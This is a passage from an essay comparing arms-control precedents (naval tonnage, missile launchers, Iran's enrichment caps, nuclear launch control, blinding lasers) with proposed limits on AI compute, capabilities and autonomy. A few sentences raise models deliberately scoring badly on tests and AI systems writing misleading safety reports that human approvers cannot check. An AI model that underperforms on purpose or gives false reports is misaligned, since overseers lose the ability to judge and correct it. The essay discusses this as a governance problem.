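| Natural, 0.7% | 218 kg | 0% |
| 3.67% | 27 kg | 64% |
| 20% | 4.6 kg | 90% |
| 60% | 1.5 kg | 98% |

A cap on enrichment level alone would therefore have achieved little, because Iran could have stockpiled uranium enriched to 3.67% and then quickly enriched it to weapons grade. So the deal also limited the stockpile to about 203 kg of enriched uranium and the enrichment plant to 5,060 older centrifuges. Negotiators wanted Iran to need at least a year to make enough material for one bomb.

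The limits roughly achieve this. By the IAEA's measure, one bomb takes about 28 kg of uranium enriched to 90%. Enriching the permitted stockpile to that level would yield 7.6 kg and require about 530 units of enrichment work. The other 20 kg would have to come from natural uranium, which would require about 3,900 units. If each centrifuge did 0.9 units a year, 5,060 of them would need about 12 months to produce the full amount. If the stockpile of uranium enriched to 3.67% were unlimited, they would need about five months.

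The IAEA checked the enrichment level with samples and continuous monitors, and the limits held until the deal broke down politically. The United States left in 2018. Iran exceeded both the stockpile limit and the enrichment cap in July 2019, and reached 60% enrichment in April 2021. The deal had allowed Iran to do limited research on better centrifuges all along, and Iran used those machines to enrich faster once it abandoned the caps.

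### What made a number usable

| Cap | What states counted | What the number left out | When a treaty dealt with the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Battleships, 1922 | Ships and their tonnage | Cruisers, submarines and small carriers | 1930 |
| Missile launchers, 1972 | Silos and submarine tubes | Warheads on each missile | 1991 |
| Nuclear tests, 1974 | Yield, estimated from tremors | Accuracy, and large warheads tested at reduced yield | Never |
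| Enrichment, 2015 | Percentage, stockpile and centrifuges | Little, apart from some centrifuge research | Limited from the start |

Governments argued least about objects they could count from outside. Nobody disputed how many silos the Soviet Union had, but American officials and scientists argued for years about how large its nuclear tests were.

Limiting a countable object helps only while the count tracks the danger. Tonnage was a fair measure of a battleship's power, but by 1941 aircraft had made battleships less important. The count of launchers stopped tracking the danger almost as soon as the two governments adopted it. The enrichment cap worked better because negotiators understood the physics and limited several quantities together, so a gain in one could not easily make up for the limit on another.

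How fast the technology improves also matters. Under the 1922 treaty, a battleship was expected to serve for 20 years before its owner replaced it, and a conference on new technology was scheduled after eight. Eight years was soon enough for ships, but on the same timetable, an AI limit set in 2018, when language models could barely write a coherent page, would have stayed unchanged until 2026.

### The thresholds already in law

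Several governments already use training compute to decide which AI models need closer attention. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP poses "systemic risk". Its developer must notify the European Commission, test the model for dangerous behaviour, reduce the risks it finds, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. The developer can argue that the model poses no such risk despite exceeding the threshold, and the Commission can apply the same duties to a model below the threshold that it considers dangerous.

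California's 2025 law on frontier AI uses a threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP. A company that trains a model above this threshold and has more than $500 million in annual revenue must publish its plan for managing catastrophic risks and report critical safety incidents to the state. New York's RAISE Act, which also uses 10²⁶, takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (2026).

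A company may still train a model that crosses one of these thresholds, and usually sell it, as long as it does the extra work. A threshold for duties can therefore be fairly crude. If a harmless model crosses it, the developer loses some time and money, whereas a ban set at the wrong level would either forbid a useful model or permit a catastrophic one. These laws show that companies can estimate and report their compute, but they are little evidence that companies or governments would accept a ceiling on it.

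Such rules can also disappear quickly. President Biden's 2023 order required companies to report training runs above 10²⁶ FLOP, and President Trump revoked it in January 2025.

### A ceiling on training

The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues would cap training compute by banning any new training run above 10²⁴ FLOP and any further training of an existing model above 10²³ FLOP. For runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, inspectors from both the United States and China would have to check the code and data at the data centre and approve the run in writing. They could pause the run if the model showed worrying abilities. Smaller runs would need no approval.

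| Training compute | Rule | Source of the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Above 10²² FLOP | Approval and monitoring | Draft agreement |
| Above 10²³ FLOP | No further training of existing models | Draft agreement |
| Above 10²⁴ FLOP | No new training runs | Draft agreement |
| Above 10²⁵ FLOP | Extra duties | European Union |
| Above 10²⁶ FLOP | Extra duties for large companies | California and New York |

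The proposed ban starts at a tenth of the training compute that triggers Europe's extra duties, and a hundredth of California's threshold. Scher and colleagues chose this limit because they do not expect smaller training runs to produce dangerous models with current algorithms, and because it leaves some room for algorithms to improve. It is slightly below the compute used to train some of the stronger models of 2025, such as DeepSeek-V3, which took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. By their count, companies had trained between 50 and 100 models above the limit by mid-2025. People could keep using these models, since many of the weights are public and could not be recalled.

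The draft also limits hardware. Any cluster of chips more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100s, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be in a declared and monitored facility. Governments would have 120 days to find and register these clusters, would update the register every 90 days, and would need approval to move chips. The two leading powers could also cap the number of AI chips that factories make each year.

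The figure of 16 comes from calculating how long a training run would take. An H100 can do at most about 2 × 10¹⁵ low-precision operations per second, the kind that training uses. Sixteen of them running at half that speed would do about 1.6 × 10¹⁶ per second, reaching 10²² FLOP in about a week and 10²⁴ in two years. A hobbyist could do small experiments without registering anything, but a secret training run that reached the banned level would take impractically long.

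A developer could get round this by combining clusters that each stay within the registration limit, much as navies built cruisers right up to the 10,000-ton limit. Ten unregistered clusters of 16 chips, working together at full speed, would reach the banned amount of computation in 73 days and cost about $5 million. This would violate the draft, which treats clusters that work together as one, but inspectors would have to notice ten small sites instead of one large one. Slow connections between the sites would make the run take longer, and the draft would restrict research into distributed training, which aims to overcome that delay.

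The other research restrictions cover methods that make general AI models more capable or much cheaper to train, as well as better AI chips and ways to manufacture them. An international body would classify each restricted topic as prohibited or controlled, and governments would monitor the controlled work. Research on particular applications, such as medical diagnosis or self-driving cars, would remain unrestricted. The body could let such projects train models with more than 10²⁴ FLOP under supervision.

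If a country broke the rules or refused to join, others would first impose sanctions and export controls. As a last resort, the draft authorises sabotage and military strikes on the chips. This goes well beyond the usual remedy for a violation under the naval and missile treaties, which was to build more ships or missiles.

### Why compute is only a stand-in

Scher and colleagues would prefer to limit models' capabilities but, like Barnett, they think developers cannot predict those capabilities before training. Developers know roughly how much compute a training run will use, because they choose how many chips to run and for how long. Compute is therefore one of the few relevant quantities a government can check before a dangerous model exists.

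Training compute tracks the danger only loosely, however. Two models trained with the same compute can differ greatly if one had better data or a better design, and the compute needed for a given ability falls every year. Some of this improvement comes in jumps. According to an estimate that Scher and colleagues cite, the transformer design alone cut the compute needed by a factor of about seven, equivalent to about two years of ordinary progress. Another such discovery would suddenly weaken the cap, much as putting multiple warheads on each missile weakened the cap on launchers.

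A limit on training also does not cover the compute that people use to run a model. Since late 2024 developers have improved results by letting models work on a problem for longer before answering. The model's owner can do this after training, so it adds nothing to the FLOP total that the inspectors approved. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that this trend could undermine their plan if governments wait too long.

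Proposals also differ widely on where to set the limit. Aguirre shares the aim of preventing superintelligence, but his proposed cap of 10²⁷ FLOP is a thousand times higher than the one Scher and colleagues propose. Part of the difference is that he relies on liability to restrain systems below his cap. But such a large gap between two proposals with the same aim means that the numbers are mostly guesses, as Scher and colleagues say of their own.

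### Ceilings based on test scores

Governments could instead limit abilities directly, by forbidding any model that scores above a certain level on a standard test, or benchmark. Gains in efficiency would not weaken such a rule, since it would apply however much compute the model had needed. But AI benchmarks go out of date very quickly.

In March 2026 the ARC Prize Foundation released *ARC-AGI-3*, a set of unfamiliar interactive puzzles that people can solve, and the best AI model scored 0.5%. Claude Opus 5 scored 30% in July, the foundation reported in *Claude Opus 5*. GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% in September, the foundation reported in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. If negotiators had set a ceiling of 50% in March, it would have been a hundred times the best model's score, and a company would have passed it within six months.

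The hardest level of FrontierMath, a collection of research-level mathematics problems, lasted only a little longer. When that level launched in July 2025, the best model solved about 5% of the problems. QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a corrected version in September 2026, and that Epoch AI, which runs the test, then declared it saturated. A saturated test cannot distinguish a very good model from a much better one. METR, a non-profit that measures the length of tasks AI models can complete, has a similar problem, and warns in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (2026) that its measurements above 16 hours are unreliable.

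Scores also depend on how the test is run. GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7%, but on the same day it scored 99.9% on the same puzzles with supporting software that used features OpenAI had designed. Under a ceiling of 80%, whether the model was legal would have depended on the software used in the test. Governments argued for years over a few seismic formulas, and they would probably argue over how to run these tests too.

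The tests can be faulty too. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026) describes an update that addressed errors in 42% of the collection's problems. A company that wanted to stay below a ceiling would also have a reason to make its model score badly, for instance by training it to fail certain questions. Today's benchmarks mostly face the opposite problem, because companies want high scores.

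Even a perfect test would come late, since somebody has to train a model before anyone can test it. Evaluators could test a model partway through training, as the draft agreement allows. Test scores are more useful as a warning that a compute cap needs to change than as a replacement for the cap.

### Whether a cap could still buy time

Supporters of a cap can accept most of these objections, because a limit that fails after five years is still useful if people use the time well. MIRI says its proposed halt is meant to create time to study and solve the problems that superintelligence presents. Scher and colleagues think five years might reduce the risk substantially, though they would prepare for a much longer halt.

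They set the limit low to allow for error. Nobody has seen a catastrophe from a model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP, so there should be some margin between the ban and the danger. Inspectors would test the models that companies trained in the monitored range below the ban, which is meant to show how fast that margin is shrinking. If those models became more capable from one year to the next, the thresholds could come down.

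The draft also allows much faster revision than the old treaties did. If waiting posed a security risk, the head of its technical body could change a threshold immediately, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless the United States and China both approved it. Scher and colleagues value this need for consensus because it prevents governments from relaxing the rules under short-term pressure. It also lets either country block tighter rules. That would have mattered little for battleships, because a 35,000-ton limit allowed the same size of ship ten years later. A fixed compute cap allows more capable models every year, so a government that wanted a looser limit could get one by refusing to revise the cap.

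The low threshold would, however, bar companies from training models of a size they now train routinely, many of them harmless, and each reduction would bar more. Companies would have strong reasons to train right up to the limit and then look for gains elsewhere, as navies did when they built cruisers up to the 10,000-ton limit. Better algorithms are the most obvious source of such gains, so the cap would depend heavily on the research restrictions. Those restrictions set no numerical limit, so officials would have to decide case by case whether to permit a paper on efficient training.

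The Iran deal is the most encouraging precedent, because its negotiators limited several connected quantities and worked out how long a violation would take. The draft likewise combines limits on training, clusters, chip production and research. But the deal's negotiators knew how much uranium a bomb needs and how much work each centrifuge could do, and nobody can yet do the equivalent calculation for superintelligence. The deal also left Iran its centrifuges, which it used once the deal collapsed, and the draft would leave the world its AI chips. Scher and colleagues considered destroying the chips, after which a violator might need a decade or more to rebuild. They decided against it because people would lose the AI they already use.

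A conservative cap, lowered regularly, could plausibly delay dangerous models by several years, or longer if the research restrictions worked. That would be roughly in line with past limits, since the battleship limits lasted nearly 15 years and Iran's enrichment limit lasted less than four.

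## Keeping the decision to launch nuclear weapons with humans

Some limits on technology do not require a numerical threshold. For example, several nuclear-armed states have promised that humans will keep control over the decision to launch nuclear weapons. This is probably the closest precedent for a limit on AI autonomy, because it concerns AI itself, the United States and China have both endorsed it, and it rules out one use of AI without restricting others.

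### The steps before a launch

Satellites and radars scan for incoming missiles, and computers turn their signals into a warning. Officers assess whether the warning is real. A political leader (in the United States, the president) decides what to do. If the leader decides to launch, command posts transmit a coded order, and crews check the code and launch the missiles.

Automation and basic AI have been part of nuclear weapons systems for decades, as Rautenbach points out in *On Integrating Artificial Intelligence With Nuclear Control* (2022). Computers were already processing American radar warnings in the 1960s. Until 1991, the United States also kept a few missiles that carried radio transmitters instead of warheads. If an attack had cut communication links on the ground, these missiles could have broadcast the launch order from high above the country. They automated the order's transmission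 but not the decision to launch, because a person had to record the order first.

Decision-support software can sort radar signals, estimate the size of an attack or suggest a response. A government can promise that people will decide whether to use nuclear weapons and still automate nearly everything that leads up to that decision.

### Perimeter

The Soviet Union came closest to automating the decision. Its leaders feared that an American strike could kill them before they ordered retaliation, so their engineers built a system called Perimeter, better known in the West as the Dead Hand. It went on duty in 1985.

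Valery Yarynich, a Soviet colonel who worked on nuclear command systems, said that Perimeter normally lay dormant and that the high command could switch it on in a crisis. Sensors would then monitor Soviet soil for the light, radiation and shock waves of nuclear explosions, while the system checked whether its links to the General Staff still worked. If the sensors had detected explosions and the links had failed, authority to launch would pass to a few duty officers in a deep bunker. They could fire command rockets, which would fly across the country and broadcast the launch order directly to the surviving missiles. In a test in November 1984, a command rocket sent the order to a long-range missile at Baikonur, and the missile launched.

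On this account, Perimeter automated the transfer of authority and the delivery of the order, but officers still made the final choice. They would have decided while cut off from their superiors, with little information beyond the system's report that their country was under nuclear attack.

Little of this comes from published official documents. Bruce Blair, a former American missile officer, described the system publicly in 1993, and the journalist David Hoffman later interviewed several people who had worked on it. The witnesses disagree on the most important point, which is whether the system could launch without a human decision. A former deputy chief of staff of the Soviet missile forces told American interviewers that the sensors could trigger a launch even if every leader was dead. Yarynich and others said that the Soviet Union had considered a fully automatic version and rejected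 it. In 2011 the commander of Russia's missile forces said that Perimeter was still on duty, but Russia has never publicly explained how it works. The command rockets are therefore well attested, but the evidence for the officers' role comes from a few people's memories.

If Soviet leaders did reject the automatic version, their decision is better evidence of restraint than a public promise, because they made it in secret and had nobody to impress.

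### The false alarm of 1983

On 26 September 1983, before Perimeter was ready, a new Soviet satellite system reported that the United States had launched a missile, and then four more. Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was the duty officer at the warning centre south of Moscow. The computer rated the warning as highly reliable, but Petrov told his superiors that it was false.

He later explained that he expected a real American attack to involve hundreds of missiles, since five would do little except invite retaliation. He also did not trust the new system, and ground radars showed nothing, though they could not yet have seen missiles so far away. He said he thought the odds that the attack was real were about even. Investigators concluded that the satellites had registered sunlight reflected from high clouds as the flames of rocket engines.

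A made-up example shows why doubt was reasonable. Suppose a warning system gives one serious false alarm every ten years, and the chance of a real surprise attack in any year is 1 in 1,000. False alarms would outnumber real attacks by a hundred to one, so even if the system never missed an attack, an alarm would have only about a 1% chance of being real. A computer could do this calculation, but somebody would have to supply the chance of an attack. The computer couldn't learn it from past cases, because nobody has ever launched a surprise nuclear attack on a nuclear-armed state.

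Petrov kept Soviet leaders from being told that a false alarm was real, at a time when relations with the United States were very bad. But he controlled no missiles, so people exaggerate when they say that he alone prevented a war. Pavel Podvig, who studies Russia's nuclear forces, doubts that the leadership would have launched on the satellite warning alone.

Petrov exercised his judgement at the assessment stage, so a government could replace him with software and still say truthfully that a human decides whether to launch.

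### What governments have promised

The Western nuclear powers made the first clear commitments in 2022. In its Nuclear Posture Review, the United States promised to keep a human "in the loop" for "all actions critical to informing and executing decisions by the President" about using nuclear weapons. Britain promised in its defence AI strategy to maintain "human political control" of its nuclear weapons at all times. In August the United States, Britain and France jointly told the members of the nuclear non-proliferation treaty that they would maintain "human control and involvement" in actions critical to such decisions.

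Because they include the word "informing", these promises could cover Petrov's job, but each government decides for itself which actions are critical.

China joined in November 2024, when Presidents Biden and Xi met in Lima. According to the White House, they affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", and China's summary echoed this (BusinessLIVE's *Humans, not AI, should control nuclear arms, Biden and Xi agree* (2024)). This wording covers the decision but not the information used to make it. The United States had spent months trying to draw China into nuclear arms talks, but they got no further than this statement, which required neither side to give anything up.

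A month later, the US Congress put similar language into its annual defence act. The act makes it American policy that AI should not compromise nuclear safeguards, including "the principle of requiring positive human actions in execution of decisions by the President". It sets no penalty. A 2023 bill that would have barred federal funding for any system able to launch a nuclear weapon without meaningful human control did not pass.

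In 2025 Mexico proposed a United Nations resolution on the subject. It passed in committee by 115 votes to 8, with 44 abstentions, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* (2025). The full General Assembly adopted it on 1 December by 118 to 9, again with 44 abstentions. The Assembly demanded "human control and oversight" of all nuclear "command, control and communications systems", which include warning and assessment. The United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee* (2025) lists the opponents as Argentina, Burundi, the Central African Republic, North Korea, France, Israel, Russia, Britain and the United States. Six of the nine states with nuclear weapons therefore voted no, including the three that had made the promises of 2022. China, India and Pakistan did not vote against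 it.

The opponents probably had different reasons. On the same day, the Assembly voted 167 to 5 to continue talks on military AI in general. The United States and Russia opposed that too, but Britain and France did not, so Britain and France seem to have objected specifically to the nuclear text. They had already promised something nearly as broad, but may have disliked the Assembly demanding it in a resolution that opens by calling the total elimination of nuclear weapons the only absolute guarantee against their use (UN General Assembly's *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025)).

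American opposition fits a wider policy. In September 2025 Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told the Security Council that his government rejected "centralized control and global governance of AI". Explaining its vote on one of the military AI resolutions, the United States called itself the "gold standard" for using AI and said it would rather discuss the subject outside the UN.

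Russia may also want to avoid committing to limits. An article from the Russian International Affairs Council, a Moscow think tank, says that Russia uses or plans to use AI to improve missile warning and make its nuclear control systems more resilient. It adds that outside restrictions are difficult to discuss under such conditions. But it distinguishes AI that supports a decision from AI that acts directly.

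The United States and China returned to the subject in autumn 2026. After the September summit, the Chinese account said that "AI must be kept under human control", while the American account announced a dialogue and the incident channel. War on the Rocks' *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (2026) points out that these arrangements include no means of enforcement or verification, and calls them confidence-building measures rather than arms control. The US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, expected the dialogue to include ways of "keeping human judgment firmly in command" (The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026)).

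Presidents Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen in November. Bessent said afterwards that both sides agreed that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved" (The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). This covers more than nuclear weapons, but VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that the two governments did not put it in any written statement. They also have not explained what counts as a major operation or how anyone would monitor compliance.

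The two presidents and Vladimir Putin also issued a joint declaration in Shenzhen on 19 November. It repeated that nobody can win a nuclear war and promised talks on nuclear risks but set no date for them (The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026)). The text, published in Newsbomb's *«Ένας πυρηνικός πόλεμος δεν πρέπει να διεξαχθεί»* (2026), does not mention AI, so Russia missed an obvious chance to join the Biden–Xi formula. At a meeting in early December, 75 states that support banning nuclear weapons called for full human control of them, but none of the nine nuclear-armed states attended (ETV Bharat's *అణ్వాయుధాలు ఏఐ నియంత్రణలో వద్దు* (2026)).

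| Commitment | Warning and assessment | Decision to launch | Carrying out the order |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States and joint statement with Britain and France, 2022 | Humans in the critical actions | Human | Humans in the critical actions |
| Biden and Xi, 2024 | Not covered | Human | Not covered |
| US defence act, 2024 | Not mentioned | The president's, by assumption | Positive human action |
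| UN resolution, 2025 | Human control and oversight | Human control and oversight | Human control and oversight |
| Trump and Xi, 2026, as told by Bessent | Not covered | A human "involved" | Not covered |

The only text that plainly covers every step is the UN resolution, which most nuclear-armed states opposed.

Armed forces are already using the freedom the narrower wording leaves them. The Pentagon is building a joint command network in which AI sorts information to speed up commanders' decisions, and Fujimoto and Benz note that bringing in nuclear command is one of the network's five priorities. The Straits Times' *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* cites Lora Saalman of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, who wrote in February that both countries showed signs of integrating AI more deeply into nuclear systems. It also reports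 that Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University wants the two countries to agree on a definition of "meaningful human control", because otherwise each could use the same words to justify a different degree of autonomy.

### The argument for an American Dead Hand

In August 2019 two American defence academics, Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin, proposed that the United States build an automated system of its own. They argued that stealthy cruise missiles and fast, manoeuvrable hypersonic weapons were shortening the time between detecting an attack and being hit. A land-based missile takes about half an hour to travel between Russia and the United States, and one launched from a submarine near the coast can take less than half as long. Officers need part of that time to confirm the attack and reach the president. Lowther and McGiffin feared that an enemy might soon be able to destroy the American leadership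 before it could respond, and might therefore be tempted to try. They suggested an AI system, with responses chosen in advance, that could detect an attack, decide what to do and direct American forces.

There are serious arguments for the proposal. A president who chose the responses calmly beforehand might choose better than one with six minutes to think. An enemy who knew that retaliation was certain would have less reason to attack. Some people who worked on Perimeter made the related argument that a leader who could rely on retaliation after his death would feel less pressure to launch on a doubtful warning.

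That last argument supports a system that waits for nuclear explosions, but it counts against one that launches on warning. A launch-on-warning system would have had to judge the 1983 alarm by itself. Its designers could test it only on simulated attacks, and an enemy or a hacker might find a way to deceive it.

The United States can also deal with short warning times in a less dangerous way. It keeps a large share of its warheads on submarines that an enemy cannot reliably find, so it could still retaliate after losing its land-based missiles. It could also fund communications and command posts that would survive an attack, which would let a president wait. NTI, an American non-profit that works on nuclear dangers, says it is hard to justify fighting a nuclear war at machine speed, particularly when the weapons exist mainly to deter.

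The US military did not take up the idea. General Jack Shanahan, who ran the Pentagon's AI centre, was asked about it in September 2019. He said nobody was keener than he was to bring AI into the armed forces, but nuclear command was the one area where he would pause.

The answers are convincing about the launch decision but weaker against using AI in warning systems. Rautenbach thinks AI there could reduce human error and bias in a crisis, but warns that it could also subtly and unexpectedly raise the risk of nuclear use. If the software were usually right, officers would get used to trusting it, and an officer in Petrov's position might lack both the experience and the confidence to overrule it.

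### How far the precedent carries over to other AI

Keeping the launch decision with people has required giving up little. A president who insists on deciding in person loses a few minutes when ordering a nuclear strike, which no leader has done since 1945. The armed forces can still use AI for nearly everything else.

Each government also had its own reason to keep the decision with humans. A leader who let a machine launch nuclear weapons would give up the greatest power of the office and might die because of a software fault. That explains why the United States, Britain and France could make their promises without asking for anything in return. In war, by contrast, unilateral restraint is rare. *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence*, by Lamberth and Scharre, cites a study of 48 wars that found this.

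Only nine states have nuclear weapons, so few governments have to hold back. But nobody can check that they are doing so. Lamberth and Scharre think an adversary probably could not observe limits on AI in nuclear command. The claim that restraint has held therefore means only that, apart from disputed accounts of Perimeter, nobody has revealed a fully automatic launch system. States can tolerate this uncertainty mainly because a rival that secretly automated its launch decision would gain little that they would need to match.

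In commerce, limits on autonomy would meet almost none of these conditions. Suppose a company's AI agent takes 1,000 actions a day and an employee spends 30 seconds approving each one. The approvals would take more than eight hours, so the agent would save the company very little work. Managers don't want an agent to empty the company's bank account, so they will probably limit some actions without being told to, but they have less reason to worry about harm to outsiders. Millions of businesses and individuals can run agents, so a rule would have to cover far more parties than the nine nuclear-armed states.

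AI research is a closer match in one respect, because few companies can train a leading model. But a company that secretly let its models do research without supervision might pull ahead, and its competitors would then want to do the same. Promises that nobody can check would be much less stable among these companies than they have been among nuclear powers.

Limits on AI autonomy in research look most feasible for a few rare and serious decisions, such as starting to train a new model, letting a model control its own computers, or publishing its weights. Requiring a person to approve these decisions would add perhaps a few days to a project that takes months. Amodei's rule against models building their own successors without human intervention is one such limit.

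Such a rule would have the same gap as the Biden–Xi declaration. If AI models designed the successor, ran the safety tests and wrote the report on the results, the executive who approved the training run would get almost all of their information from the models. Closing the gap would take much more than requiring a signature, because the company would need people who understood the work well enough to notice a false report and had time to check it.

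## Whether limits on particular AI abilities and uses have held

Leaders had their own reasons to keep control of the decision to launch nuclear weapons, but something that armies or companies want is harder to limit. The ban on blinding lasers is a useful comparison for the talks on autonomous weapons because both fall under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty whose members decide by consensus.

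### Blinding lasers

In October 1995 the convention's members adopted a protocol against laser weapons "specifically designed" to blind people permanently. It protects the naked eye and eyes behind ordinary glasses. Blindness counts as permanent if it is incurable and leaves vision worse than 20/200, roughly the American threshold for legal blindness. States may not use such weapons or transfer them to anyone, but the protocol doesn't mention developing or storing them.

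Armies kept all their other lasers, which they can still use to measure distances, guide bombs, damage an enemy's sensors, or dazzle people (briefly overwhelm their sight). Accidentally blinding someone with a permitted laser does not break the ban, although armies must take feasible precautions against it. The protocol did not prevent the United States, Britain and Israel from later developing lasers that shoot down drones.

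States agreed to ban blinding lasers when the weapons were close to deployment but no army yet relied on them. The US Army was developing a rifle-mounted laser, and a Chinese company was advertising a portable one at arms fairs. Sweden and the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) had campaigned for a ban for years. Shortly before states adopted the protocol, the Pentagon gave up lasers designed to blind, and it then cancelled the rifle-mounted one. It lost little by doing so, because a soldier close enough to blind is usually close enough to shoot, and cheap copies would have threatened American pilots. By Scharre and Lamberth's standards, the weapon was easy to ban because it was horrible and had little military value.

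The ban on blinding laser weapons has been judged to have "worked remarkably well to date". No army is known to have used lasers to permanently blind enemy troops since the ban, although the protocol has no inspectors. In 2018 the United States complained that lasers from a Chinese base in Djibouti had slightly injured the eyes of two airmen, which China denied. In 2023 the Philippines accused the Chinese coast guard of temporarily blinding some of its sailors. Neither reported injury was severe enough to meet the protocol's definition. A campaign of blinding would be hard to hide, because the victims would turn up in hospitals with similar injuries.

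The ban is good evidence that a narrow rule can last thirty years without hindering related technology. It is weaker evidence of restraint, since armies might have abandoned the weapon anyway.

### What counts as an autonomous weapon

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons in Geneva since 2014, and for most of that time they could not agree on how to define them. The ICRC defines an autonomous weapon as one that selects a target and applies force to it without human intervention. A 2025 draft, quoted in Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 4*, similarly covered weapons that can "select and engage" a target. Delegates argued over whether to add "identify", and by December the *CCW GGE LAWS Rolling Text* (2025) listed all three verbs. The addition narrows the definition, because a weapon must do everything on the list by itself to be covered. If a person did the identifying,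 the weapon's maker could argue that the definition did not apply.

The expert group finally agreed on a text in September 2026. Hours before its adoption, the chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, said that the definition depends on what a weapon "is capable of", according to an automatic United Nations transcript. He said the group had considered and not adopted proposals based on the purpose of a weapon's design, which is the test the laser protocol uses. A capability test is harder to evade, because it applies even if an army says that it normally keeps a human in charge. But it also covers far more weapons, perhaps including the guns that navies already use to shoot down incoming missiles automatically. Governments are unlikely to accept strict rules for everything under so broad a definition.

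The chair also distinguished between weapons by how officers assign their targets. A weapon falls inside the definition if officers give it a category, such as tanks, and let it choose among those it finds. It apparently falls outside if officers pick out a particular enemy formation themselves.

### Autonomous weapons in use

Both kinds are already in use in Ukraine. Usually, an operator chooses a target and software steers the drone through the last seconds of the attack, because jamming often cuts the radio link as the drone gets close. Hindustan Times' *A drone picked its own target, and killed three in Ukraine* reports that both armies now use this method routinely. Ukraine's defence ministry said in September that successful strikes with AI guidance had risen tenfold since the start of the year, and that a human still decides when to use the guidance.

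On 6 July the operators of a Russian drone sent it towards a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia without designating a target. Its software chose one, probably propane tanks it had been trained to recognise, but the drone missed, hit an apartment building and killed three people. An analyst at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, called this the first documented case of a fully autonomous Russian drone killing civilians, according to a summary of a New York Times investigation.

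Investigators learned how the drone worked because it had cameras but no antenna for contacting an operator, and because its computer was unencrypted. A more careful manufacturer could add an antenna and encrypt the software. The wreckage might then look the same whether a person or the software had chosen the target, so inspectors could not rely on detecting violations afterward.

Ukraine's rules forbid fully autonomous targeting in the final stage of an attack, which is notable restraint for a country fighting for survival. According to *Украински AI*, a Bulgarian summary of a New Scientist report, one Ukrainian manufacturer wants the rules changed. He says that in a single test two years ago, ten of his drones were sent to the front near Bakhmut, set to destroy whatever they met, and that they killed two Russian soldiers.

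### The talks in Geneva

The September text requires people to exercise judgement and control over these weapons, and restricts weapons that cannot comply with the laws of war. But those laws already forbid indiscriminate attacks, so much of the text repeats existing obligations.

The ICRC had asked for more in its *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026). It wanted to forbid autonomous weapons that target people and limit the others to targets that are military by nature, such as tanks and warships. A bus carrying soldiers would not qualify, since it might be carrying civilians by the time the weapon struck. The draft did not include the ban on targeting people, which would have been a simple rule, much like "no gas".

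Governments then weakened the text further. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots Ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) blames Russia and the United States, among others, for the removal of references to design and development, ethics, and the predictability and reliability of weapons. The ICRC had called the predictability and reliability requirements essential. Human Rights Watch is not a neutral source, since it campaigns for a treaty, but Austria also complained that a few delegations had demanded fundamental changes at the last minute.

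States explained their positions at a preparatory meeting a week later, recorded in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. Russia saw no convincing argument for new restrictions and said autonomous weapons could help armies comply with the laws of war. The United States praised the text but wanted several more years of technical work. India also wanted to keep deliberating and warned against stigmatising new technology. Austria said another round of discussion would settle nothing and called for negotiations on a protocol.

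By then 76 states supported negotiations. In October, 163 states backed a call for them in a UN General Assembly committee. But the review conference in November needed consensus. Russia held up the first day by objecting to the agenda, and the United States proposed spending five years on optional guidelines, according to KIOS's *Killer robots* (2026). RBC-Ukraine's *Росія не зняла заперечень* (2026), citing The Guardian, adds that Britain, France, Germany, Japan, South Korea and Turkey also preferred a non-binding agreement. This may oversimplify the position of France, which had said in September that it could accept a mandate to negotiate.

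The conference ended before dawn on 21 November with a compromise. Governments have two years to "elaborate" an instrument on autonomous weapons, and the expert group will recommend whether it should be binding (Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026)). The UN's disarmament chief called this a significant achievement. It is some progress, because the previous mandate covered only the elements of a possible instrument, but the compromise doesn't require any state to stop building or using these weapons in the meantime.

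The need for consensus made it easy to obstruct binding limits on autonomous weapons, but it cannot fully explain why states failed to agree on them, since the same rule applied when states banned blinding lasers in 1995. The larger difference is that autonomous weapons are useful. They keep working when the enemy jams their radio links, and one operator can launch many of them, whereas blinding lasers offered armies little they lacked.

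The states that want a treaty could negotiate one elsewhere, as others did for landmines in 1997. The United States, Russia and China never joined the landmine treaty. Many countries still destroyed their stocks under it, but Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states have left since Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine made mines seem necessary again. A new treaty without the major military powers might also lose members when they feel threatened.

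### Uses that the European Union forbids

Civilian uses are easier to restrict, because a government can order companies in its territory to stop without asking a rival to do the same. The European Union's AI Act has banned eight practices since 2 February 2025:

- manipulating people in ways that cause significant harm
- exploiting people's age, disability or poverty in ways that cause significant harm
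- scoring people on their behaviour and then treating them badly in unrelated or disproportionate ways
- predicting that someone will commit a crime from their profile or personality alone
- building facial recognition databases by indiscriminately collecting pictures from the internet or security cameras
- reading emotions at work or in schools, except for medical or safety reasons
- inferring traits such as race, religion or political opinions from people's biometric data
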